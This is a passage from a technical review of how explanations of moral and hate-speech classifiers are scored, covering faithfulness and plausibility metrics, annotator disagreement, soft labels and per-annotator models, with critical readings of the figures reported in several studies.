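In the "cruel joke" example at the start, the first of the two classifiers gave "harm" a probability of 0.60 for the full text, 0.80 for "cruel" alone and 0.05 for "joke" alone. If the explanation selects "cruel", its comprehensiveness is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55 and its sufficiency is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20.

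Eilertsen and colleagues attribute negative sufficiency to the removal of distracting context, whereas Vargas and colleagues take it as a sign that the explanation and the prediction are inconsistent. In the example, the first reading is correct. "Cruel" drives the prediction, and the classifier becomes more confident without "joke" because "joke" is evidence against harm.

The second classifier also gave the full text a probability of 0.60, but it gave 0.40 for "cruel" alone and 0.30 for "joke" alone. Selecting "cruel" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.30. That is still the highest score for a single word, since deleting "joke" would lower the probability by only 0.20. The explanation is equally good for both classifiers, but one score is almost twice the other.

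*Normalized AOPC* (2024) demonstrates this problem with simple models. The highest and lowest scores that any explanation can reach depend on the model, so comparing raw scores across models can be misleading. The paper proposes rescaling each score between those limits, which would give "cruel" a score of 1 for both classifiers in the example. Finding the limits takes a lot of computation because the number of possible word orders grows very quickly with the length of the text.

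Disputed labels can lower the maximum possible comprehensiveness score, which measures how much the predicted probability drops when an explanation's words are deleted. If a classifier gives "harm" a probability of 0.95, deleting words can reduce it by at most 0.95. If annotators disagreed about similar tweets and the classifier gives only 0.55, the drop can be at most 0.55. A classifier that has learned to give less confident predictions on disputed tweets may therefore have lower comprehensiveness than an overconfident one, even if its explanations identify the right words just as often.

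Disagreement can also change which label the scores describe. Suppose a classifier trained on one panel's labels gives a tweet 51% for "harm" and 49% for "cheating", and a classifier trained on another panel's labels gives the reverse. The usual procedure explains the predicted label, so one score concerns the evidence for harm and the other concerns the evidence for cheating. The researcher can avoid this by fixing one label for both classifiers, as in the nested experiment.

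Human rationales can affect faithfulness scores indirectly. DeYoung and colleagues turn continuous attributions into a set of words by selecting the highest-scoring words, as many as people highlighted on average in that dataset. If annotators highlight long phrases, the procedure deletes more words, and the model's confidence usually drops more. They also offer a version that avoids this dependence by averaging the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

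Plausibility and faithfulness can rank explanation methods in opposite orders. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, LIME and random word scores on a single classifier of film reviews:

| Method | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 |

Attention weights resembled human rationales most closely, but deleting LIME's top words changed the prediction the most. LIME's AUPRC was barely better than random, so a researcher who looked only at plausibility might have rejected it.

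### Do soft rationales produce better explanations?

Muscato and colleagues studied whether explanations improve when training preserves annotators' disagreement. They used HateXplain, in which three people labelled each post as normal, offensive or hateful, and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments that two experts labelled as offensive or not.

| Measure of agreement | English corpus | Portuguese corpus |
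|---|---|---|
| Labels, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Rationales, Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Average IoU between annotators' rationales | 0.35 | 0.67 |

The paper names the Portuguese corpus for both IoU figures, but the context suggests that 0.35 is for the English one. Mathew and colleagues reported a slightly higher alpha of 0.46 for the English labels.

Most of the tests used the method of Eilertsen and colleagues, which treats a BERT classifier's attention weights as its explanation. Training penalises the classifier for wrong labels and for attention weights that differ from the human rationale. Muscato and colleagues varied the labels and rationales that the classifier was trained to match. "Hard" training used the voted label and the majority rationale. "Soft" training used the share of annotators who chose each label and the share who highlighted each word. Two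 intermediate versions kept the voted label but replaced the majority rationale, one with every word that any annotator had highlighted and the other with randomly sampled words.

The table shows their results for this method. Higher is better in every column except sufficiency.

| Corpus and training | IoU score | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, hard | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
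| English, any highlighted word | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| English, random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.380 | −0.010 |
| English, soft with cross-entropy penalty | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.332 | 0.012 |
| English, soft with KL penalty | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| Portuguese, hard | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
| Portuguese, any highlighted word | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
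| Portuguese, random words | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 | 0.268 | 0.073 |
| Portuguese, soft with cross-entropy penalty | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 | 0.142 | 0.289 |
| Portuguese, soft with KL penalty | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

On both corpora, soft training brought the predicted probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. Muscato and colleagues conclude that both hard and soft scores favour softer representations, which is true of the predicted labels but not of the explanations in general. On the Portuguese corpus, hard training was best on all five explanation scores, often by a wide margin, and the paper acknowledges that hard training tends to give the strongest hard plausibility scores there. On the English corpus, soft training with the KL penalty led on token F1, AUPRC and sufficiency but not on the other two scores.

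Hard training has an advantage on the IoU score and token F1 because the reference is the same kind of majority rationale that the classifier was trained to reproduce. This cannot fully explain the Portuguese result, because hard training also scored higher on AUPRC (0.831 against 0.814), which Muscato and colleagues describe as a soft score that takes graded human rationales into account.

Lower confidence after soft training could partly explain the lower comprehensiveness. It doesn't explain the worse sufficiency on the Portuguese comments, because low confidence on the full text also limits how far the probability can fall when only the rationale remains.

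The study used one fixed random seed. Its hard results for English match the five-seed averages in Eilertsen and colleagues' paper to three decimal places, so it probably took those averages from the paper and compared them with single runs of the new versions. In the earlier paper, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.005 for the IoU score and 0.002 for token F1. If soft training is about equally stable, the gap between 0.539 and 0.530 on English is too small to mean much, but the gap between 0.716 and 0.429 on Portuguese is far too large to come from the seed.

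Soft training also had more chances to succeed, because the team tried it with several penalty formulas and reported the best configurations, whereas the hard version used its original formula. Choosing the best of several runs tends to exaggerate performance unless the choice is based on separate data.

The version trained on random words got the highest IoU score on the English posts. If the program drew those words from the whole post, the classifier could learn little from them about human reasons, and the result would cast doubt on what the IoU score measures. If it drew them only from words people had highlighted, the result would be much less surprising.

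The scores often conflicted. Muscato and colleagues also tested Masked Rationale Prediction, which first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of human rationales and then trains it to classify. On the English posts, switching this method from hard training to soft training with the KL penalty raised its IoU score from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435. Researchers who reported only one score could therefore conclude that the switch helped or hurt, depending on which score they chose. Across the roughly ten configurations compared on English, the correlation between the two scores was 0.01.

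The team also asked five people to rate 40 of the English explanations from 1 to 5. The raters agreed closely on some, but for a sexist joke about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two rated the explanation's plausibility as 4 and the others gave it 3, 2 and 1. They also had to judge whether the highlighted words had influenced the model, which they could not observe. Those ratings probably measure how convincing an explanation looks rather than how faithful it is to the model.

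### Word lists for each moral category

The studies above score explanations of individual texts. In 2023 Liscio and colleagues introduced Tomea, a method that summarises what a moral classifier has learned about a whole subject. They trained seven BERT classifiers, one for each subject in the Twitter corpus, and computed SHAP values for every word in every tweet. They then added up each word's values for each of the ten moral categories, which produced ten lists per subject and 70 in total. In the fairness lists for All Lives Matter and Black Lives Matter, for example, "equality" scored very highly.

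Tomea measures the distance between two word lists for the same category by comparing the standardised scores of all the words they share. To test these distances, the team showed people the top ten words from three subjects and asked whether subject A was more like B or C. There were 105 comparisons for each of the ten categories, or 1,050 in total. Three of the 159 crowd workers did each comparison, and their answers agreed fairly well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.66.

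The correlation between the workers' answers and Tomea's distances was 0.4 on average but varied greatly by category:

| Foundation | Correlation for the virtue | Correlation for the vice |
|---|---|---|
| Care/harm | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Fairness/cheating | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Loyalty/betrayal | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Authority/subversion | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Purity/degradation | −0.05 | 0.35 |

Neither the rarity of a label nor annotators' agreement on it explains the pattern. Fairness has the highest correlation, although only four of the hate-speech tweets carry that label, and across the ten categories the number of labels was only weakly related to the result (0.24). Annotators of the Twitter corpus agreed more about cheating than about betrayal, but betrayal has a much higher correlation here. Liscio and colleagues suggest that for some categories the differences between subjects may be small or hard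 to see, which would make the workers' choices close to random.

The workers judged whether lists were similar, not whether the words were good reasons for a moral label, so these correlations are not plausibility scores. The workers also saw only ten words, while the distance used thousands. A category such as purity could therefore score badly even if its word list accurately described the classifier.

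The word lists contain some information about how the classifiers behave. A classifier trained on one subject tended to do better on another when the two subjects' lists were close, with a correlation of −0.79 between the lists' distance and F1. The relationship did not hold for the Baltimore and hate-speech tweets, in which many moral labels are rare.

Liscio and colleagues interpret differences between the word lists as differences in moral language. Among the strongest words for subversion were "overthrow" and "mayhem" in All Lives Matter, and "encourage" and "defiance" in Black Lives Matter. They suggest that Black Lives Matter regards subversion more favourably. They may be right, but the annotators also differed between subjects, so the lists could reflect what each group of annotators counted as subversion. A new random seed might also change the lists, particularly for categories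 with few examples.

### Moral rationales in four languages

In *MFTCXplain*, Trager, Vargas and colleagues (2025) collected human rationales for moral labels on 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. Annotators decided whether each tweet was hate speech and assigned it up to three moral labels, with the most prominent first. For each label, they highlighted the shortest stretches of text that conveyed it.

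The instructions discouraged annotators from using the same words for more than one label. This makes the categories easier to tell apart but can distort the reasons annotators give. In a tweet about police beating an unarmed man, "unarmed" could support both harm and cheating. An annotator who has already used it for harm would have to find other words for cheating. Two annotators who agree on both labels but list them in a different order could then give different rationales for each.

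Only the Portuguese tweets had two annotators. The average IoU between their rationales was 0.59 for the first label, 0.63 for the second and 0.55 for the third. The annotators had discussed their disagreements once before these figures were calculated, which cleared up some misunderstandings and raised agreement. X-MuTeST likewise raised agreement on rationales by giving annotators extra guidance and having them repeat the work. Such figures show how well people agree after coordinating, and a new panel working independently might agree less.

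Trager and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B with three styles of prompt. F1 reached 0.836 for hate speech but ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 for moral labels, even though they counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of the tweet's labels. Both models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance.

The comparison with human rationales is more useful, because it shows how much depends on the method of scoring. On the Portuguese tweets, the average IoU between a model's rationale and the human one ranged from 0.10 to 0.34, well below the agreement between the two people. The team also calculated a version that compares the model's rationale with each of the human rationales for a tweet and keeps the best match:

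best-match IoU = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ IoU(Mᵢ, Hᵢⱼ)

Here N is the number of tweets, Mᵢ is the model's rationale for tweet i, and Hᵢⱼ is the human rationale for its moral label j. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o mini scored 0.10 on the ordinary measure and 0.44 on this one. Llama's best-match score reached 0.565, close to the human figures, but those were calculated without choosing the best match, so comparing the two would overstate how human-like the model was.

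The other three languages have no human score to compare with. GPT-4o mini's best ordinary score on the Italian tweets was 0.41. That would be about as good as a second Italian annotator who scored 0.40 against the first, but far worse than one who scored 0.80.

### A classifier trained on one person's moral rationales

Vargas and colleagues added moral labels and rationales to the 7,000 Brazilian comments in HateBRXplain. Two women, one liberal and one conservative, labelled the comments. They did not agree on any moral label for 306 of the 3,500 hateful comments, or about 9%.

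The team reports weighted kappas of 0.811 for the first moral label, 0.671 for the second and 0.612 for the third. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two people choose neighbouring points on a scale, but moral categories have no order, because harm is no closer to cheating than to degradation. The values may therefore depend on how the team numbered the categories. The calculation also leaves out comments where one annotator gave no label in that position. The kappas measure agreement only on labels, not how much the two annotators' highlighted words overlapped.

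The classifier learned to match its attention weights to the first annotator's rationales, and the team then scored its explanations against the same person's rationales. A higher score shows that the classifier imitates her highlighting better, but not that the other annotator, or a reader with different moral views, would find the explanations more plausible.

The table compares hate speech detectors trained by ordinary fine-tuning with ones trained on moral rationales. BERTimbau is a version of BERT trained on Brazilian Portuguese, and mBERT is a multilingual version.

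| Classifier | Accuracy | IoU score | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, ordinary | 53.4% | 0.819 | 0.883 | 0.011 |
| mBERT, moral rationales | 54.1% | 0.837 | 0.895 | 0.024 |
| BERTimbau, ordinary | 90.3% | 0.761 | 0.846 | 0.173 |
| BERTimbau, moral rationales | 91.1% | 0.836 | 0.896 | 0.153 |

Training on moral rationales raised BERTimbau's plausibility without reducing its accuracy. But mBERT's plausibility was just as high, although its accuracy was only slightly better than chance on a dataset where half of the comments are hateful. Deleting the words its explanations selected changed its confidence by about one or two percentage points, so the explanations resembled human reasons but had almost nothing to do with the predictions. If the rationales cover most of a short comment, nearly any explanation will overlap with them, which may be why plausibility was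 so high throughout.

For the task of predicting moral labels, the headline result is a rise in BERTimbau's token F1 from 0.725 to 0.966. This figure conflicts with the IoU score in the same table. According to the paper's formulas, the IoU score is the share of comments whose IoU is above 0.5, and it was 0.24. On the other 76% of comments, token F1 can be at most 0.67. The average token F1 can therefore be no higher than

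0.24 × 1 + 0.76 × 0.67 = 0.75

At least one of the two figures must come from a different calculation or a different set of comments. The IoU score rose only slightly, from 0.235 to 0.240, which is weak evidence that this training made explanations of moral labels more plausible. Macro F1, which averages the accuracy of predictions over the moral categories, rose from 0.757 to 0.772.

Vargas and colleagues also report that their hate-speech classifier gives more plausible explanations than the one Eilertsen and colleagues trained on ordinary hate-speech rationales (an IoU score of 0.836 against 0.716). But the first classifier had to match words that express a moral violation, while the second had to match words that express hate, so the gap could mean that moral rationales are longer or easier to match.

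Any difference in length between two rationales limits their IoU, which cannot exceed the smaller word count divided by the larger. When Vargas and colleagues asked language models for moral rationales, the models selected about two words on average, while people highlighted about five. At those lengths, the IoU could not exceed about 0.4 even if people had also highlighted every word the model chose. The actual IoU was 0.11, so the models' brevity explains only part of the mismatch.

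### Finding the reason for a low score

Suppose a classifier labels a tweet "harm" and its explanation has a low IoU with the human rationale. The score alone doesn't show why. The explanation may misrepresent the classifier. It may be accurate, but the classifier may rely on words that no person would cite, such as a hashtag. The annotators may have disagreed about whether the tweet expresses harm, or they may have agreed but highlighted different words.

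A human-to-human score helps to separate these possibilities. It treats one annotator's rationale as the explanation and compares it with another's. Suppose a model's explanations have an average IoU of 0.33 with individual annotators' rationales. On a corpus like HateXplain, where annotators average 0.35 with one another, the model's explanations overlap with people's rationales about as much as those rationales overlap with each other. On HateBRXplain, where annotators average 0.67, the same score would mean that the model's explanations overlap with people's rationales much less than those rationales overlap with each other.

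| What researchers find | Likely reason for the low score |
|---|---|
| People agree on the label and highlight similar words | The explanation is inaccurate, or the classifier uses different evidence |
| People agree on the label but highlight different words | The rationale is disputed |
| People disagree on the label, and the explanation matches those who chose the predicted one | The label is disputed |

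Deleting words can help show whether an explanation is inaccurate or the classifier uses different evidence from people. If removing the words the explanation selected barely changes the prediction, while removing the words people highlighted changes it a lot, the explanation is probably wrong. If the reverse is true, the explanation has identified words the classifier relies on, and its low plausibility may reveal a fault in the classifier.

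The human-to-human score is comparable to the model's score only if both use the same formula and the same kind of reference. The average IoU of 0.35 between English annotators cannot be compared with the 0.539 in Muscato and colleagues' results, because 0.539 is evidently based on the 0.5 threshold and a majority rationale.

An annotator should not be compared with a majority that includes them. DeYoung and colleagues did this on several of their datasets, which makes people look more consistent than they are. In the tweet "Beat unarmed protesters? Cowards!", the person who highlighted "beat unarmed" has an IoU of 0.5 with the majority rationale, but without that person's vote, no word would have a majority. A fairer method leaves out one annotator at a time, builds the reference from the others, and scores both the model and the omitted annotator against it.

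A model can exceed the human-to-human score if it selects the words that most annotators have in common, because it can then agree with individual annotators more than they agree with one another. With two or three annotators per text, the human-to-human score for any one tweet is very uncertain, so it is more useful to average it over many tweets, separately for each moral category. For the English, Italian and Persian tweets in MFTCXplain, adding a second annotator for even a few hundred tweets would make the missing human-to-human comparison possible.

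## Training on the disagreement instead of a single voted label

When annotators split two to one over whether a tweet expresses harm, a developer can train the classifier to predict the split, or to predict each annotator's answer separately, instead of using only the majority label. Both approaches keep information that a vote discards, and both change how much one annotator's answer can affect the classifier.

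### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of the panel that chose each label. Let hₖ be that share for label k, and pₖ the probability that the classifier gives it. The training penalty, known as cross-entropy, is

L = −Σₖ hₖ log pₖ

With a voted label, h is 1 for the winning label and 0 for the others, so the formula reduces to the usual −log p. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits the penalty into the entropy of the annotators' answers, which training cannot change, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the share of annotators who chose each label. The KL divergence is zero only when the two match, so the ideal classifier gives a tweet with a two-to-one vote for harm a 67% probability of harm.

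The classifier computes pₖ from a score zₖ with the softmax function, so log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Substituting this into the penalty and differentiating gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − hₖ

As with voted labels, the correction is proportional to the gap between the prediction and the target, but the target is now the share of the panel that chose the label. Suppose a classifier gives "harm" a probability of 95% and the panel voted two to one for it. With the voted label, the gap is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so training raises the probability slightly. With the soft label, the gap is 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28, so training lowers it.

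A developer can get the same correction on average without computing any shares. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that drawing one annotator's label at random for each text has the same expected penalty and gradient as using the soft label. Listing every annotation as a separate training example also gives the same gradient, except that texts with more annotators count for more.

### How far one vote moves the target

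With a panel of three, one changed vote affects the two kinds of target differently:

| Votes for and against harm | Change in the voted target | Change in the soft target |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 becomes 2–1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2–1 becomes 1–2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1–2 becomes 0–3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Each changed vote shifts a soft label by the same amount, while most changes leave a voted label as it was and one that crosses the voting threshold reverses it. Which label is more stable depends on how divided people are. If a share q of possible annotators would mark a tweet as harm, the soft label from a random panel of three has variance q(1 − q)/3. The voted label has variance P₃(1 − P₃), where P₃ is the probability that the panel votes for harm.

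| Share who would mark harm | Average voted target | Variance of the voted target | Variance of the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 20% | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.053 |
| 40% | 0.352 | 0.228 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

Soft labels help most on disputed tweets. When 40% of people would see harm in a tweet, the soft label varies about a third as much as the voted one. At 10%, it varies slightly more, because a single dissenting vote changes the soft label but not the voted one. The voted label is steadier there partly because it is usually zero, which understates how many people would see harm.

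In logistic regression, changing a label by a third shifts the weights by about a third as much as flipping it. In the one-word model, where five of ten voted labels were "harm", changing one more to "harm" moved the word's weight from 0 to 0.41. If ten panels of three annotators supply soft labels that average 50% "harm", changing one annotator's vote to "harm" raises the average to 53.3% and the weight to 0.13. The word's attribution changes with its weight.

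Soft labels do much less to correct for an annotator with a consistent habit. In the earlier example, one annotator always marks authority when a comment mentions an official, and each of the others does so 20% of the time. If this annotator is on a panel of three, the average soft target rises from 20% to 47%. With voting, the chance of an authority label rises from 10% to 36%. The shift is about 26 percentage points either way, and averaging over many comments does not remove it.

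### What soft-label training has achieved

Singh and colleagues compared soft and voted labels on three tasks. They kept a pretrained network fixed, trained a small classifier on its output, and repeated each comparison with ten seeds. Lower KL divergence is better.

| Task | Annotators per item | Accuracy, voted | Accuracy, soft | KL divergence, voted | KL divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
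| Natural language inference | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Ambiguous photographs | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators' answers on all three tasks and raised accuracy on one. KL divergence fell by about 20% on average across the tasks. The paper gives the average as 32%, which is the figure for photographs alone. KL divergence also varied less between seeds for photographs (a standard deviation of 0.021 against 0.073) and for politeness, but not for inference. Because KL divergence is averaged over each task here, its spread does not show whether predictions on individual texts became more stable.

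Label smoothing is a cheaper way to make a classifier less certain. It takes a little probability from the voted label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested whether this works as well as collecting more answers, using 3,113 sentence pairs for natural language inference, each with 100 annotators. The main test measured how closely the classifier's uncertainty about each pair correlated with the annotators' disagreement. The correlation was 0.64 with soft labels, 0.49 with voted labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing. Smoothing treats every text as equally doubtful, so it cannot teach a classifier which texts people disagree about more.

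Kohli then built soft labels from smaller random panels. About ten annotators were enough for most of the improvement in KL divergence, but the correlation needed 20 to 50. These thresholds may differ for moral labels. Still, the Twitter corpus averages only 3.7 annotations per tweet, and a panel of three can only produce shares of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. A soft label of 33% could easily come from a tweet that 10% or 60% of people would mark as harm.

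When there are few votes per item, it may be better to train the classifier on one vote at a time than on soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated panels of five for their photographs and measured the penalty against the full set of answers. The penalty was 0.586 with soft labels and 0.560 when they drew one of the five votes on each pass through the data. With all the votes, the two methods were nearly equal. Drawing single votes consistently did better with small panels, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

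Another option is to collect more information from each annotator. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, asked people to assign probabilities to an image's possible labels, so that a few annotators could supply a detailed soft label. With this method, an annotator of the Baltimore tweets could have entered 60% for cheating and 40% for harm instead of choosing between them.

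### One output for each annotator

A soft label records how many people chose "harm" but not who they were. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested three BERT designs that predict each annotator's answer:

- The ensemble trains a separate network for each annotator, which is slow and gives each network only one person's labels.
- The multi-label design uses one network with a single output layer that predicts all the annotators' answers together.
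- The multi-task design also shares one network but gives each annotator a separate output layer.

The model trains only on the answers annotators gave, so they can label different texts. To produce a single label, it predicts every annotator's answer and takes a vote. In a hate-speech dataset with 18 annotators, each post gets 18 predicted votes, although only about three people read it. The label should therefore depend less on which annotators read the post, provided the model can predict how the others would have judged it.

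On seven yes-or-no tasks covering hate speech and six emotions, the multi-task design matched or outperformed a classifier trained on voted labels. The spread of its predicted answers predicted disagreement among annotators better than conventional uncertainty measures did.

Modelling each annotator separately requires enough labels from each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output per group. This approach outperformed both voted labels and individual models on several subjective tasks. It would be hard to apply across the whole Twitter corpus, because researchers can measure agreement only between people who labelled the same tweets.

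### An annotator layer for moral foundations

Ren and colleagues applied this idea to the Twitter corpus. Their classifier takes a tweet and an annotator's ID and predicts whether that person marked the virtue, the vice or neither. BERT first turns the tweet into its usual vector of 768 numbers. An annotator layer, adapted from earlier work on crowdsourced labels, then adjusts the result in one of two ways.

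The bias-only variant computes three scores that are the same for everyone and adds three numbers belonging to the annotator:

scores for annotator j = Wh + b + Bⱼ

Here h is BERT's summary of the tweet, W and b are the shared output layer, and Bⱼ is the annotator's row in a 23 × 3 matrix of 69 numbers. Training pushes the average row toward zero so that the shared scores describe a typical annotator. The table shows an invented example for the care foundation.

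| | Care | Harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scores | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Probabilities from the shared scores | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| The annotator's adjustment | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Adjusted scores | −1.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Probabilities for this annotator | 5% | 62% | 34% |

Because the adjustment is the same for every tweet, it can represent an annotator who marks harm readily, but not one who does so only when the police are responsible.

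The linear variant can represent such a person. It compresses BERT's summary to 256 numbers, z, and gives each annotator a separate output layer:

scores for annotator j = Wⱼz + bⱼ

Each annotator now has 771 numbers instead of three, and the words of the tweet can affect each person's predicted answer differently.

Ren and colleagues tested both variants on five splits of the data, keeping all the annotations of a tweet on the same side of each split. They compared the variants with an ordinary fine-tuned BERT that was not given the annotator's identity. The scores are macro F1, averaged over virtue, vice and neither, on a scale from 0 to 100.

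| Foundation | Ordinary BERT | Bias-only | Linear | Gain from BERT to linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 57.3 | 64.6 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Care | 67.4 | 70.2 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 71.1 | 74.9 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 64.3 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 62.7 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 10.2 |

Authority and purity gained the most and fairness the least. Ren and colleagues link this to the distinction between binding and individualizing foundations, but loyalty, a binding foundation, gained hardly more than care, an individualizing one.

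Some improvement was inevitable, because a classifier that gives one answer per tweet must mispredict at least one label when two people disagree. A classifier that is also given the annotator's identity can predict both labels correctly. The categories with the most disagreement therefore had the most room to improve. The ordinary BERT in this comparison was also trained on individual annotations, which amounts to soft-label training, so the gain comes from identifying who gave each label, beyond what the split among annotators provides.

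Much of what the bias-only variant learned may simply be how often each annotator uses each label. When Ren and colleagues replaced its learned adjustments with each annotator's relative label frequencies, calculated by counting, performance was comparable. The two sets of adjustments differed in size but usually had the same direction. Identifiers may also help for a reason unrelated to moral outlook. Different clusters of annotators worked on different subjects, so an identifier carries information about the subject and therefore about how common moral labels are. Measuring the gain from identifiers within a single subject would show how much this matters.

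The ranking changed when the team scored the models on voted labels. They averaged the predictions for all 23 annotators and compared the result with an ordinary BERT trained on voted labels. The bias-only variant did about as well as BERT, and the linear variant did substantially worse. The average includes predictions of how people would label tweets on subjects they never worked on, and the linear variant has many more parameters that can be wrong there. Ren and colleagues conclude that good performance on voted labels can hide differences between people. A good model of individuals can also be a poor source of the single label that many applications need.

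### A study that combined soft labels with attributions

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) trained large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on soft labels for hate speech, abuse of chatbots, irony, and stance on controversial topics. They compared these models with others trained on voted labels and applied attribution methods to some of the predictions. The table gives macro F1 against the voted labels.

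| Task | BERT, voted | BERT, soft | RoBERTa, voted | RoBERTa, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 47.8 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 72.3 |
| Abuse | 45.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 49.0 |
| Irony | 56.8 | 61.0 | 66.8 | 69.4 |
| Stance | 39.2 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 61.1 |

Soft labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, but some of the voted-label models had failed to learn the task. About 91.5% of the hate-speech test posts are labeled "not hateful". Always predicting that label gives a macro F1 of 47.8, exactly the score of the voted-label BERT. Its 45.1 on abuse also matches the score for always predicting the most common label. Such failures can depend on the random seed or the training settings, and the tables don't show how much scores vary between seeds. The gains of three to four points on irony are therefore more believable than the 23-point gain on hate speech.

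The team picked the five texts on which each of two models was least confident, and presented one from each model. Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME emphasised different words in explaining these texts. On a message abusing a chatbot, for example, Integrated Gradients and LIME both ranked a swear word first, but Integrated Gradients ranked "don't" and "have" next, while LIME ranked "abuse" next.

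Muscato and colleagues suggest that these inconsistencies reflect the subjectivity of the tasks. Their example counts against this, because every annotator had labelled the message abusive. Attribution methods also give conflicting explanations of a single fixed model on much less subjective tasks. The comparison cannot show how soft labels affect explanations, because the soft-label model came from the abuse task and the voted-label model from the irony task. The team also did not retrain a model to see whether its explanations changed.

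### Prompted models and voted labels

A language model that labels tweets from a written prompt isn't trained on annotators' labels for the task, so replacing an annotator cannot change its answers. Changing the wording of the prompt could. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen text with the label above a randomly chosen text without it. Rewording two sentences of the prompt changed AUC by at most 0.01 for any moral foundation, as did running the same prompt five times.

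The structure of the prompt mattered far more than its wording. Asking about all five foundations together, instead of in five separate prompts, raised F1 on the Reddit corpus by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation. Asking the model for reasons before labels made the results worse. The claim that prompt wording has little effect therefore holds for the one rewording that Chen and colleagues report, but not for prompts in general. Like accuracy, AUC can also stay steady while predictions for individual tweets change.

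Prompted models are still scored against annotators' labels. *MoVa* uses Twitter and Reddit labels that at least half of a panel supported, so a model is marked wrong whenever it sides with a minority. One of the paper's examples, from another dataset, is the sentence "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships." The model labeled it as concerning liberty, but the human annotation did not, so the model's answer counts as an error. Chen and colleagues suggest that the human label may be noisy or the question subjective.

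Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, found that most papers proposing methods for learning from disagreement still evaluated them against single labels. On such a test, a method that accurately reproduces the panel's split can score no better than one trained on the voted label, or even worse.

### Is disagreement signal or error?

Singh and colleagues make the most direct case for treating disagreement as signal. They argue that when people legitimately disagree about a text, the correct target is the distribution of their answers, which a single label misrepresents. This argument suits moral labels well if, as the Twitter corpus team held, there is no objective standard for checking them.

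Several findings support training on the disagreement. Ren and colleagues found that people show consistent personal patterns when they label moral foundations. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports similar patterns among the four annotators of VariErr NLI. One chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction", and they also differed in how they wrote their explanations. Soft labels can also improve accuracy beyond what correcting the original labels achieves. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) first replaced the original labels of images with a new majority label, then replaced that with soft labels. The switch to soft labels added between 4.0 and 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on the more ambiguous of its two datasets.

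One argument for treating disagreement as error is that annotators make slips, such as the "degradation" label on "no justice, no peace". Suppose that nobody sees degradation in a set of tweets, but each annotator enters that label by mistake 2% of the time. With panels of three, about 6% of the soft labels will give degradation a share of at least a third, while only about 0.1% of the voted labels will be wrong. For a category as rare as purity, such slips could make up a noticeable part of what the classifier learns. Adding annotators would not remove them from the soft labels, because their average share would stay at 2%.

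Consistent patterns in an annotator's labels are also weaker evidence of a moral outlook than they appear, because mistakes can be consistent too. An annotator who misread the instructions and always confused two codes would be very easy to predict, and an annotator layer would learn that confusion as readily as a moral outlook. Ren and colleagues show that disagreement is partly learnable, which rules out purely random noise but doesn't establish their claim that it is a feature of the task "instead of annotation noise". Linking annotators' patterns to their answers on a moral questionnaire would be better evidence.

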